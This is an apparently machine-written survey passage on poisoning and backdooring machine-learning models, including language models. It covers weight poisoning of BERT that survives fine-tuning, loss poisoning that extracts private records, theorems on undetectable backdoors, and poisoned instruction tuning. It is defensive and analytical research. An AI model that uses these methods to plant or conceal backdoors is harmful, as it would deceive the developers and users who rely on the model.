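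The publisher of a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) usually knows less about the victim. Anybody can publish on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pose as a mirror for a popular model or offer a version specialised for some field. The publisher can't stop a team that downloads the checkpoint from fine-tuning it or adding filters, and probably never learns what they did.

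Insiders and intruders target the developer's own model, so they don't need anybody to choose it over its rivals. Banerjee, who writes on AI security for the policy institute IAPS, imagines foreign operatives stealing the credentials of several pretraining engineers. The operatives use this access to learn how the company filters its data, then fill public code repositories with poison that will pass the filters. The break-in gives them white-box knowledge, but they change only public data. This hypothetical case shows why an intruder might not touch the training code, because reading the filters leaves less for the developer to discover than editing the training run.

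An insider who tampers with the run has to avoid detection by colleagues, who can check its records. Banerjee considers direct changes to the weights a lower priority than poisoned data because such changes are fairly easy to detect. Developers save snapshots during training and record the loss at each one, so setting weights to zero or adding random noise would cause a sudden jump that anyone checking would see. But both of these are sabotage, which makes the model worse. A careful backdoor is designed to preserve ordinary performance and should change the loss much less, so Banerjee's argument doesn't apply to it.

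Banerjee also suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, if the developer can be sure that nobody has altered the data since training. This could expose a trigger in the data, but it would probably miss a backdoor added to the weights after training, because that backdoor's trigger need not appear in the data.

An intruder who reaches the servers that run the finished model can replace its weights with a poisoned version without interfering with training. Banerjee calls this a model swap attack and recommends keeping signed records of how the developer trained each model and regularly checking the deployed weights against a reference hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does). The intruder loses control of the model when the developer restores the correct weights. Hashes help less against a dishonest publisher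 because, as Kurita and colleagues point out, a matching hash is only as trustworthy as the source that issued it.

### Poison that has to survive the victim's fine-tuning

Kurita and colleagues worked at a time when most users of language models downloaded general-purpose weights and fine-tuned them into classifiers. The attacker controls the weights before fine-tuning, and the victim controls everything after. If FT(θ) stands for the weights the victim ends up with after starting from θ, the attacker wants to

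minimise *L*_P(FT(θ)) over the released weights θ,

where *L*_P is low when inputs containing the trigger get the attacker's label. The fine-tuned model must also do about as well on clean inputs as one that started from honest weights. This is the data supplier's two-level problem again, except that the attacker now chooses the starting weights instead of the data.

A simple attack trains the backdoor in and ignores what the victim will do next. Fine-tuning may then overwrite it. By the approximation behind gradient matching, one fine-tuning step of size η changes the attacker's loss by about

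−η (∇*L*_P · ∇*L*_FT),

where *L*_FT is the victim's loss and ∇ marks a gradient. The step therefore weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions. Kurita and colleagues added a penalty for such conflicts to the attacker's loss. They also chose rare letter combinations such as "cf" as triggers and gave them internal representations resembling those of words associated with the target label. Fine-tuning barely changes the representation of a word that almost never occurs in the victim's data.

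They tested two levels of knowledge. With full data knowledge, the attacker has the victim's fine-tuning set, which is realistic if the victim uses a public dataset. Under domain shift, the attacker has only a dataset for a similar task, such as longer film reviews in place of the victim's short ones. The attacker doesn't know the victim's learning rate or other settings in either case. The victim model was BERT, then a standard starting point for classifiers. In the table, "success" is the share of triggered inputs from the other class that got the attacker's label. "Clean" is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 (a score that weights the classes equally) for the other tasks.

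| Task | Attacker's data | Simple attack: success / clean | Full method: success / clean | Unpoisoned model: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Victim's own | 100% / 91.5 | 100% / 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment | Other film reviews | 14.5% / 83.1 | 100% / 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Toxic comments | Victim's own | 99.2% / 78.3 | 100% / 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxic comments | Other comments | 74.2% / 81.2 | 96.7% / 80.7 | 80.2 |
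| Spam | Victim's own | 97.1% / 41.0 | 57.8% / 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Spam | Other emails | 97.3% / 41.0 | 60.5% / 68.8 | 99.0 |

For sentiment and toxicity, a related dataset worked almost as well as the real one. Spam was harder. Kurita and colleagues conjecture that spam emails contain such strong signals that a few odd words can't outweigh them. The simple attack reached 97% on spam only by ruining the classifier. When the attacker used a different email dataset from the real one, even the full method cut the clean score by 30 points, which any victim would notice.

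Ignorance of the victim's settings mattered more than these results suggest, because the victims in the table all used the same mild settings. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 32 to 8, success on sentiment fell to 63% with the victim's data and 50–56% with related data. Most of the drop came from the learning rate, which alone brought success down to 65%. The attack held up better on toxicity, at 100% with the victim's data and 82–91% with related data. As a countermeasure, Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate that still works, though in this test the higher learning rate and smaller batch size also lowered an unpoisoned sentiment model's accuracy by two points.

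The trigger can also be a real name. When the attacker had full data knowledge and used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the attack succeeded every time, and the model had 92% clean accuracy. The freelancer wants something similar for Corvane, but with the brand as the answer instead of the trigger.

Kurita and colleagues also proposed finding the triggers by inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and looking for rare words that often flip the label. The planted words stood out on sentiment and toxicity but less clearly on spam, and the method would struggle with a trigger made of several words. The paper's results come from small classifiers after three passes of fine-tuning. They show that an attacker can prepare for training they will never see, but the percentages are a poor guide to how the attack would work on a model that writes text and goes through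 several further stages of training.

### Changing the loss to leak private records

Few experiments vary the kind of control an attacker has over otherwise similar training runs. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) does so for an attacker who wants to extract private records. The attacker knows what a record looks like, such as a sentence giving a person's social security number, but not the number itself. After training, the attacker queries the model like any other user, with no backdoor, and tries to get it to produce the number.

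In the direct model poisoning setting, the attacker can add samples to the training data and modify the loss, but has no access to the weights after training. The attacker adds lookalike records with wrong numbers and alters the loss to lower their probability. The model learns the true record from the victim's data as usual, so it in effect memorises the true number, which the attacker has never seen, as the one likely completion among unlikely ones.

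In the data-only setting, the attacker can't change the loss. They use a surrogate and gradient matching, described earlier, to craft samples on which ordinary training pushes the weights in roughly the direction the altered loss would have. Federated learning falls between data-only access and full control of training. Several organisations train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the copies. If one of ten participants is malicious, it controls its own training completely but not the averaging or the other nine participants' training.

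Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 invented secrets in each of nine models. For four of these models, the table gives the share of secrets to which the trained model assigned a probability above 50%.

| Model | No attack | Attacker changes the loss | One participant in ten | Attacker supplies data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 0% | 99% | 85% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
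| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

Control of the loss made a large difference for the small models and practically none for the Llama models. But the small models had all their weights trained, whereas the Llama models used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, and the two groups learned from different datasets. The results therefore don't establish that data access is enough against large models. The difference also depends on how probable a secret must be to count as recovered. With a threshold of 10%, the data-only attack recovered 92–100% of secrets on every model. A secret with that probability will appear at least once in ten samples about 65% of the time.

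The data-only attacker also knew the victim's architecture and used it for the surrogate. The attack also needed the right amount of poison. In a test on a single secret in GPT-2 Small, 50 samples raised the secret's probability only to 0.09, 100 raised it to 0.44, and 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack again. An attacker inside the training run could watch the loss and adjust the amount, but a data supplier would need to find the right number on a surrogate and hope that it carried over. The models made far more passes over the data than is usual in pretraining, which makes memorisation easier. They made 20, or, in the federated test, 10 per participant in each of 80 rounds. Even so, without the attack, at most 1% of any model's secrets passed the 50% threshold, or 7% in the federated test.

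Al Mamun and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Small with differential privacy, which limits each training update and adds noise to it so that no single record can affect the model much. The model stopped producing the secret, but the attacker could still rank the true number unusually high by comparing the loss on candidate numbers with the loss on their neighbours. The paper's conclusion that differential privacy as currently deployed doesn't defend against the attack is stronger than its results support. The true number ranked first only when the noise was so low that the privacy parameter ε was infinite, meaning that there was no guarantee. At ε = 10 it ranked between 51st and 100th. The researchers also say that protection made the model much worse, and the results at ε = 10 support this.

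The threat model is also odd because the attacker in this test can rewrite the loss but leaves the privacy noise on. Someone with that much control over the training code could presumably remove the noise, unless another team runs that part of the system.

### What "undetectable" means

The company that downloads a model can at least inspect it. Whether inspection could ever be good enough is a question that Goldwasser and colleagues put in mathematical form. Let Train be the honest training procedure, which produces a classifier *h* that labels each input 1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms. The algorithm Backdoor produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. The algorithm Activate takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly altered input *x*′ such that

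*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the output of Backdoor from the output of Train. That is, for every test *T* that runs in reasonable time, the difference

|Pr[*T*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. "Reasonable time" means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Undetectability has two versions, which differ in what the inspector can see. Under **black-box undetectability**, the inspector can send inputs and read outputs but can't see inside the model. Under **white-box undetectability**, the inspector has the model's full description, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues warn in a footnote that "white-box" here describes the inspector's access, not the attacker's. Most poisoning papers use the term for the attacker's access. An attacker who plants a black-box undetectable backdoor may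 have complete control of training, and a white-box undetectable backdoor is harder to plant.

A backdoor can also be non-replicable, which means that someone who sees examples of altered inputs still can't make new ones without the key. This matters once the attacker starts using the backdoor, because the victim may keep the inputs.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved, and for which networks

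Their black-box theorem holds for every training procedure if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends). The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the trained classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker changes the output. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. No efficient procedure can find an input on which the two models differ, even by reading the weights, because that would require forging a signature. The backdoor is also non-replicable.

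But an inspector who reads the weights may well find a signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this construction. The inspector could therefore know that a model has a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

Their white-box theorems apply to much simpler networks. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with a single hidden layer of the form

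*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ).

Training learns only the output weights *w*ᵢ and leaves the randomly drawn vectors *g*ᵢ fixed. The attacker replaces the random draws with numbers that look equally random but follow a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every term, which flips the label. Telling the two kinds of numbers apart would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

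This attack requires tampering only with the random number generator. The attacker still runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so a client who demanded proof of this would still get a backdoored model unless the client also supplied or verified the random numbers. The attack's weakness is that the backdoor is replicable. Anyone who sees an input before and after alteration can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

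The 2022 paper also proves that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of every loss is zero. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then leaves the network, and any backdoor in it, unchanged. However, anyone who tried to fine-tune it would see the training loss stay flat throughout.

A defender can sometimes neutralise an undetectable backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over many slightly noisy copies of an input removes the effect of any sufficiently small change the attacker makes to that input. However, the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

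### What the later papers add

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. It assumes that honest developers also pass every model through indistinguishability obfuscation before release. This cryptographic technique rewrites a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. If all models on the market are obfuscated, one with a backdoor looks like the rest. The result requires that such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". They also sketch a version for language models. Because a sentence has no last digits to alter, this version uses steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text.

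Choudhary and colleagues work with pretrained image classifiers that have more realistic designs, including a Vision Transformer. Their attack strengthens a secret direction in the final layers and hides it under random noise. Detecting the attack is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the stretch is weak enough.

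The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean one that has received the same kind of noise but no backdoor. It doesn't use ordinary training as the baseline because nobody can write down the distribution of models that training produces. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy is enough. It gives practically the same answers as the original, so any sound detector must pass it, and a detector that can't distinguish it from the backdoored model must pass that too. This is right for a detector that is supposed to judge only whether a model has a backdoor. But if honest publishers have no reason to add such noise, a cautious buyer can reject any model that contains it, with the minor drawback of rejecting some harmless ones. A buyer who has the original weights can see that the file has changed.

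The experiments also fall short of the theorem because adding the backdoor lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, while adding noise alone changed it by at most 0.2. For ResNet-18, a common image network, on photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 94.3% with noise and 85.2% with the backdoor. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell a backdoored network from one with only noise added by running the test set. The Vision Transformer lost much less accuracy with the backdoor, between 0.2 and 1.4 points. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, and gives no figure for layers of any particular size.

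Three published detectors poorly distinguished backdoored models from noisy clean ones. The shares they flagged in the two groups differed by an average of 0.12 over nine combinations of network and dataset. Each share came from only ten models, and differences in either direction counted as positive, so guessing would also score above zero. Fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images had inconsistent effects. On one dataset, attack success rates stayed above 99% for two of the three networks after 20 passes, but ResNet-18's rate on the house-number dataset fell from 80% to 3%.

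Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks. In their construction, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses *n* inputs into a smaller number *m*, and training never changes it.
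- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The inspector's advantage over guessing is then at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, this bound is around 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a fast test whose advantage is of this order, so the backdoor is well hidden only if the first layer compresses heavily.

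Adding this backdoor's key to an input makes the input clearly different but leaves the network's output almost the same. The key holder can't use it to force a chosen output. In a system that matches images by comparing a network's outputs, however, they could make two different pictures match. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the key can find different inputs whose outputs match nearly as closely.

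The 2022 work lacks that last guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the random Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs even better than the key holder's, so the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no special power.

| Result | Networks covered | What the inspector sees | Unproved assumption | What the key holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
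| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist | Change the label of any input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Everything | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | Change the label of any input |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | Everything | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Choose the label of any input |
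| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Everything | Sparse PCA is hard | Send most triggered images to one class |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and the other two conditions | Everything | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for exclusivity | Make different inputs produce nearly equal outputs |

### What this means for today's transformers

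None of the white-box theorems covers an ordinary transformer language model. Training adjusts all of such a model's layers, including the first, so it is neither a random-feature network nor a network with a fixed random first layer. Developers don't release models under indistinguishability obfuscation because it is still far too slow to use. The closest case is the Vision Transformer that Choudhary and colleagues attacked, but they edited only its final classifier, not its attention layers, and used faint pixel changes as the trigger. They list language as an open question.

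These theorems also don't show that the backdoors people actually plant in language models are undetectable. Most of those backdoors come from training on poisoned examples, and nobody has proved a similar result about them, so a detector that finds them in practice doesn't contradict the theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fail their white-box standard because it tends to leave statistical traces that existing methods can detect.

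The black-box theorem applies more broadly because it holds for any training procedure that produces a classifier, including a transformer classifier. A customer who can only query such a classifier can't rule out a backdoor by testing, however many queries they send. For models that write text, the attacker also has to fit something like a signature into a natural prompt, and Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography to address this problem.

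The theorems rule out a scanner that could certify any network as free of backdoors, even for someone with the weights. A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Stronger assurance requires knowing how the model was made, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a firm ran the agreed training code with properly generated random numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The client must also specify the training procedure, so this approach is little use to a bank that hired the firm because it didn't know how to train a model.

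## What the attacker wants: targeted, triggered and untargeted poisoning

The contractor who sells loan approvals and the freelancer who promotes Corvane kettles each want a particular result. Other attackers would be satisfied with any damage. These untargeted attacks take a different amount of poison, and the victim is more likely to notice them.

### The two goals as formulas

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, define the two goals by comparing two models. Let *f* be the model the victim would have trained on clean data, and *f̃* the model the victim trains on poisoned data. An untargeted attacker wants to maximise

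Pr[*f̃*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)],

the probability, over inputs *x*, that the output changes at all. A targeted attacker picks a harmful output *y*\* and wants to maximise

Pr[*f̃*(*x*) = *y*\*].

For a classifier that sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, targeted and untargeted poisoning have nearly the same goal. If the clean model's answer is "spam", the only possible change is to "legitimate". With ten labels, there are nine possible changes, and a random one would match the attacker's choice about 11% of the time. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that the two goals largely coincide for classifiers.

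The two formulas can give very different scores for text. Suppose a model could only write three-word answers from a vocabulary of ten words. Of its 10³ = 1,000 possible answers, 999 would differ from the clean model's answer and only one would be the attacker's. Ghitu and Wicker use more realistic figures of about 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary and about 100 tokens for the answer, which give 50,000¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers. Poison that made a model reword everything it wrote would score 100% on the first formula and almost certainly 0% on the second.

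The first formula also counts harmless changes. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's examples, a model explains how to clean a kitchen surface. One answer begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water, while another begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The different first word is harmless, but the mixture is dangerous. In their other example, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 in a laboratory instruction is a small edit that could matter a great deal. They call resistance to any change "stability" and resistance to chosen harmful outputs "validity", and prove separate guarantees for each, which a later section covers.

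The second formula is too strict for most real attackers. The freelancer will accept any answer that recommends Corvane, however it is worded, so the goal is a set of acceptable outputs instead of a single *y*\*. Ghitu and Wicker allow for this by defining validity in terms of a harmful set. As the set grows, the targeted goal gets closer to the untargeted one, where the attacker accepts anything except the clean answer.

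Many papers measure untargeted attacks by lost accuracy instead of changed outputs. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call an attack "indiscriminate" if it broadly makes a model less useful. The two measures give similar results for an accurate classifier, because when a model is right 95% of the time, most changes to its outputs are for the worse. They can differ widely for a model that writes text, because it can change every sentence without making a mistake.

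### Which inputs, and which output?

Research on image classifiers usually sorts poisoning attacks into three classes, which Lu and colleagues take from the surveys by Cinà and colleagues and by Goldblum and colleagues:

- A **targeted** attack makes the model misclassify one particular test example.
- A **backdoor** attack makes it misclassify any input that contains the trigger.
- An **indiscriminate** attack lowers its accuracy overall.

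Here, "targeted" refers to a chosen input, whereas Ghitu and Wicker use it for a chosen output. The freelancer's backdoor is therefore targeted in their sense but not in the sense used here. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) use a third meaning in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, where targeted poisoning affects only certain classes.

It is clearer to ask two separate questions, which inputs the attack affects and which outputs would satisfy the attacker. Every combination of answers is possible:

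| Inputs affected | The attacker wants a chosen output | Any wrong output will do |
|---|---|---|
| One particular input | One photo of a parrot gets the label "dog" | A face-recognition system fails to recognise one person |
| Inputs with a trigger | Corvane, when the customer mentions a neighbour | Gibberish, when the customer mentions a neighbour |
| One kind of task | "Guatemala" in every poem | Bad poems, but normal answers to everything else |
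| All inputs | Corvane in every answer | More mistakes everywhere |

Specifying a trigger answers only the first question. This fits Ghitu and Wicker's threat model, which treats triggers as a possible result of poisoning rather than a separate power of the attacker. In terms of their formulas, a backdoor attacker wants a high probability of the chosen output on inputs with the trigger and a low probability of any change on all other inputs.

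### Gibberish, self-concealment and poisoned poems

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The trigger narrowly defines which inputs are affected, but almost any nonsense will do as output. The attack is still loosely targeted rather than untargeted on those inputs, because a fluent but wrong answer would count as a failure.

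The case also shows that the number of outputs that would satisfy the attacker is a poor guide to difficulty. Nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers are gibberish and would satisfy the attacker, yet a well-trained model practically never produces one. The difficulty depends on how improbable the desired outputs are under the clean model. Gibberish is also much easier to notice in use than a recommendation for a kettle. Ordinary tests would miss both, but the first customer to trigger the gibberish would probably complain.

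Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, the attack on image networks mentioned earlier, tested an attack meant to give one input any wrong output. They call this self-concealment, and imagine people submitting altered photos of themselves so that a face-recognition system later fails to identify them. Their experiment used birds and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered 10% of the training set, which is every training image in the target's class. The trained networks then misclassified the target bird 100% of the time and the target aeroplane 95% of the time. In another test, they tried to give a bird a particular wrong label and spread the same 10% evenly over all ten classes. This attack succeeded 40–50% of the time. Accepting any wrong label seems to make the attack easier even when there are only nine wrong labels,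 though the different placement of the poison may explain part of the gap.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) use no explicit trigger in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark for poisoned instruction tuning. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned examples of a writing task, such as composing a poem from a title. The poisoned responses mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some versions the item was always the same, such as "Guatemala", and in others it could be any member of a category, such as Central American countries.

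Sun and colleagues count an output on the target task as a success if it contains the chosen item. They also measure spillover, the share of outputs on other tasks that contain the item, which the attacker wants near zero. Across 16 versions of the poem attack, the success rate averaged 38.8%. On the version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Spillover averaged 0.47%, although two models averaged 1.3–1.4% and the worst single case was 6.6%. An unpoisoned model would presumably almost never mention "Guatemala" in a poem, but it might mention something from a broad category fairly often.

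Sun and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor because the input contains no special pattern. But the request for a poem works like a trigger, since it switches the behaviour on. The practical difference is that ordinary users ask for poems all the time, and a defender who searches for strange words will find none. However, anyone who reads a few of the model's poems may notice the pattern. The freelancer could similarly drop the phrase about the neighbour and recommend Corvane in answer to every question about kettles. This would sell more kettles, but the company could discover the attack by asking the assistant about kettles.

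Two features of the experiment make the attack easier than a 1% budget suggests. All the clean examples come from other tasks, so the poison makes up 1% of the training set but 100% of the examples of the target task. A victim whose data included a few hundred clean poems might be harder to poison. The poison is also less subtle than Sun and colleagues imply when they call it indistinguishable from ordinary examples. In the versions with a fixed item, the item appeared in capitals in the training responses, and half of all versions mentioned the item five times per response. Five mentions roughly doubled the success rate compared with one, so making the poison subtler also makes the attack weaker.

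### What broad damage cost in image classifiers

The clearest measurements of untargeted poisoning come from image classifiers. These measurements are a few years old, and each attack was stronger than the last, so they are best read as a record of how past attacks developed.

Lu and colleagues assumed in 2022 that the attacker knew the training data, the network and the training procedure. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean training set but could not alter the clean data. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the poison lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 1.11 points, from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Crafting the poison for ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Adding the same amount of wrongly labelled data, which requires no optimisation, lowered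 accuracy by only 0.01 points on MNIST and 0.16 points on CIFAR-10.

A year later, Lu and colleagues introduced a stronger attack that lowered the accuracy of the same two networks by 9.55 and 13.73 points, again with 3% poison. The drop on MNIST shrank to 5.87 points when they restricted the poison to the range of pixel values in the clean images, which an attacker might need to do to get past a simple filter.

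These numbers are hard to compare with the success rates of targeted attacks because the methods and measures differ. Huang and colleagues removed the difference in method by using MetaPoison for several goals. They changed only the attacker's loss, averaging it over a few target images for the narrower goals and over random batches of held-out images for the broader ones. The narrower attacks had double-digit success rates, while the indiscriminate attacks, whether against birds only or all classes, raised the error rate by a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that an indiscriminate attack is harder because the poison must satisfy many more constraints. Lu and colleagues later used MetaPoison for an indiscriminate attack on ResNet-18 with 3% poison, which lowered accuracy by 2.05 percentage points.

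| Goal | Source | Poison | Result | Change in ordinary test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bird photo labelled "dog" | Huang and colleagues | 1% | 72% success on ResNet-20 | Negligible |
| More mistakes on all photos | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | 3% | 5.54 points lost on ResNet-18 | The same 5.54 points |
| More mistakes on all photos | Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 3% | 13.73 points lost on ResNet-18 | The same 13.73 points |
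| A chosen item in poems | Sun and colleagues | 10 examples added to 1,000 | 38.8% success on average | 1 point on average, up or down |

Untargeted poisoning can take fewer poisoned images per mistake than targeted poisoning, although the table seems to show that broad damage takes many. The 2023 attack on ResNet-18 added about 1,050 images to a training set of 35,000 and lowered accuracy by 13.73 points. On 10,000 test images, that is 1,373 extra mistakes, or more than one per poisoned image. Huang and colleagues' targeted attack altered 500 images to cause one mistake, and it worked 72% of the time. In a fine-tuning test, they needed about 25 images for one reliable mistake. But an attacker who wants to ruin a model needs far more mistakes than one who wants a single parrot labelled as a dog.

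### Why the clean data resist broad damage

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the cost. Suppose the attacker has a particular set of bad weights *w* in mind. Training can settle at *w* only if the clean and poisoned data together exert no net pull on the weights there, that is, if

*g*_clean(*w*) + ε *g*_poison(*w*) = 0,

where each *g* is an average gradient of the training loss and ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. If *w* performs badly on the clean data, that data will usually pull the weights away from it, and the poison has to pull back equally hard. For the loss that most classifiers use, there is a limit to how hard one example can pull in the relevant direction. A small amount of poison therefore can't hold the weights at a sufficiently bad *w*, however cleverly the attacker designs it.

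This gives a threshold τ for each *w*. If ε is below τ, no poison can make training settle at *w*. For weights that lower ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.69 points, Lu and colleagues calculate τ = 1.29, which would mean adding more poison than there is clean data. That figure uses the constant for two classes, which they find more informative in practice. The bound they prove for ten classes is about four times lower, roughly 0.3.

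A network that misclassifies only one image can stay much closer to the clean network. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the same kind of bound for ResNet-18 weights that they moved just far enough to give a single CIFAR-10 image a chosen wrong label. Their averages run from 0.0004 to 0.0034, about a hundred times lower than the earlier figure of 0.3 or less. The comparison is limited because both figures are minimum requirements for particular weights, which the two papers chose differently. But it supports Huang and colleagues' explanation that broad damage has to overcome resistance from much more of the clean data.

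An attacker can do a lot of damage without reaching the threshold. With 3% poison, the 2023 attack was far below τ but still lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points. Adding more poison did much less further damage. The drop was 16.40 points with 10% poison and 18.33 points with as much poison as clean data.

### What the victim can see

An attacker who lowers accuracy on all inputs also lowers it on the victim's test set. With 10,000 test images, the score of a model that is right 95% of the time varies by about 0.2 points depending on which images are chosen, so a drop of 5.54 points is very unlikely to be chance. Misclassifying a single image changes the score by only 0.01 points, well within that variation. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three poisoning levels, 0%, 0.5% and 5%, and could not distinguish the levels by their training or validation accuracy curves.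 They conclude that targeted attacks are far harder to defend against, because overall behaviour stays the same and the victim doesn't know which input to check.

However, the victim needs something to compare the score with. A developer who has only trained on the poisoned data may not know that 95% was possible. The drop from 99.13% to 98.02% on handwritten digits would be easy to blame on the training settings.

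Small drops are even harder to interpret for language models. Sun and colleagues compared their poisoned models with the original models on three standard benchmarks, and scores differed by 1 point on average and by at most 3.4. They reasonably take this as evidence that the attack leaves general ability intact. But fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples might change scores by a similar amount, so an untargeted attack that lowered scores by a point or two could also go unnoticed. The benchmarks also consist of multiple-choice questions, so they don't test whether a model puts Guatemala in a poem. To catch task-level poisoning, a developer has to test the tasks that users will ask for.

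### How reliable targeted attacks are

Targeted attacks often have high average success rates, but success can vary widely between targets. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. They tried to make the model assign each photograph each of the nine wrong labels, with 1% of the training data poisoned and eight training runs per attempt. The attacker knew the clean data, the architecture and the training procedure. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked in every run for 58.67% of the 900 cases, and in less than 40% of runs for 17.44% of them.

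They attribute this to some images already being close to the boundary between classes. To measure this, they trained clean networks from 100 different random starts and recorded how often each network classified an image correctly over 40 passes through the data. They call the average for each image its ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). In each class, they then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

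The figure for easy targets probably overstates what the poison achieved. One photograph of a car in the study had an EPA of 0.0275, so clean networks almost always got it wrong. In a later comparison, Xu and colleagues dropped 1,135 of 9,000 image and wrong-label pairs because the clean model already gave the image that label, but they don't seem to have done this when calculating the 93.83% figure. The low success rate on hard targets doesn't have this problem and is the more useful result.

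Extra poison helped little with the hardest images, so an attacker with a difficult target can't necessarily succeed by increasing the budget. On ten high-EPA images, the success rate was 63.8% with 1% poison, 77.5% with 2% and 72.5% with 5%. On ten low-EPA images, 0.1% poison was enough for a success rate of 70%.

Xu and colleagues describe EPA as a reliable guide to difficulty, but their evidence supports this mainly at the extremes. On 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For another attack the correlation was stronger, at −0.511. EPA ranked difficulty poorly on TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the high-EPA images and 25% of the low-EPA ones, the reverse of what EPA would predict. Xu and colleagues attribute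 this to undertrained networks, since each class has only 500 training images.

They recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets makes attacks look more effective than they are. This is the right test if the attacker has a fixed target, such as one person's face. If any of a thousand targets would do, the attacker will pick an easy one, so the defender should worry about the success rate on easy targets.

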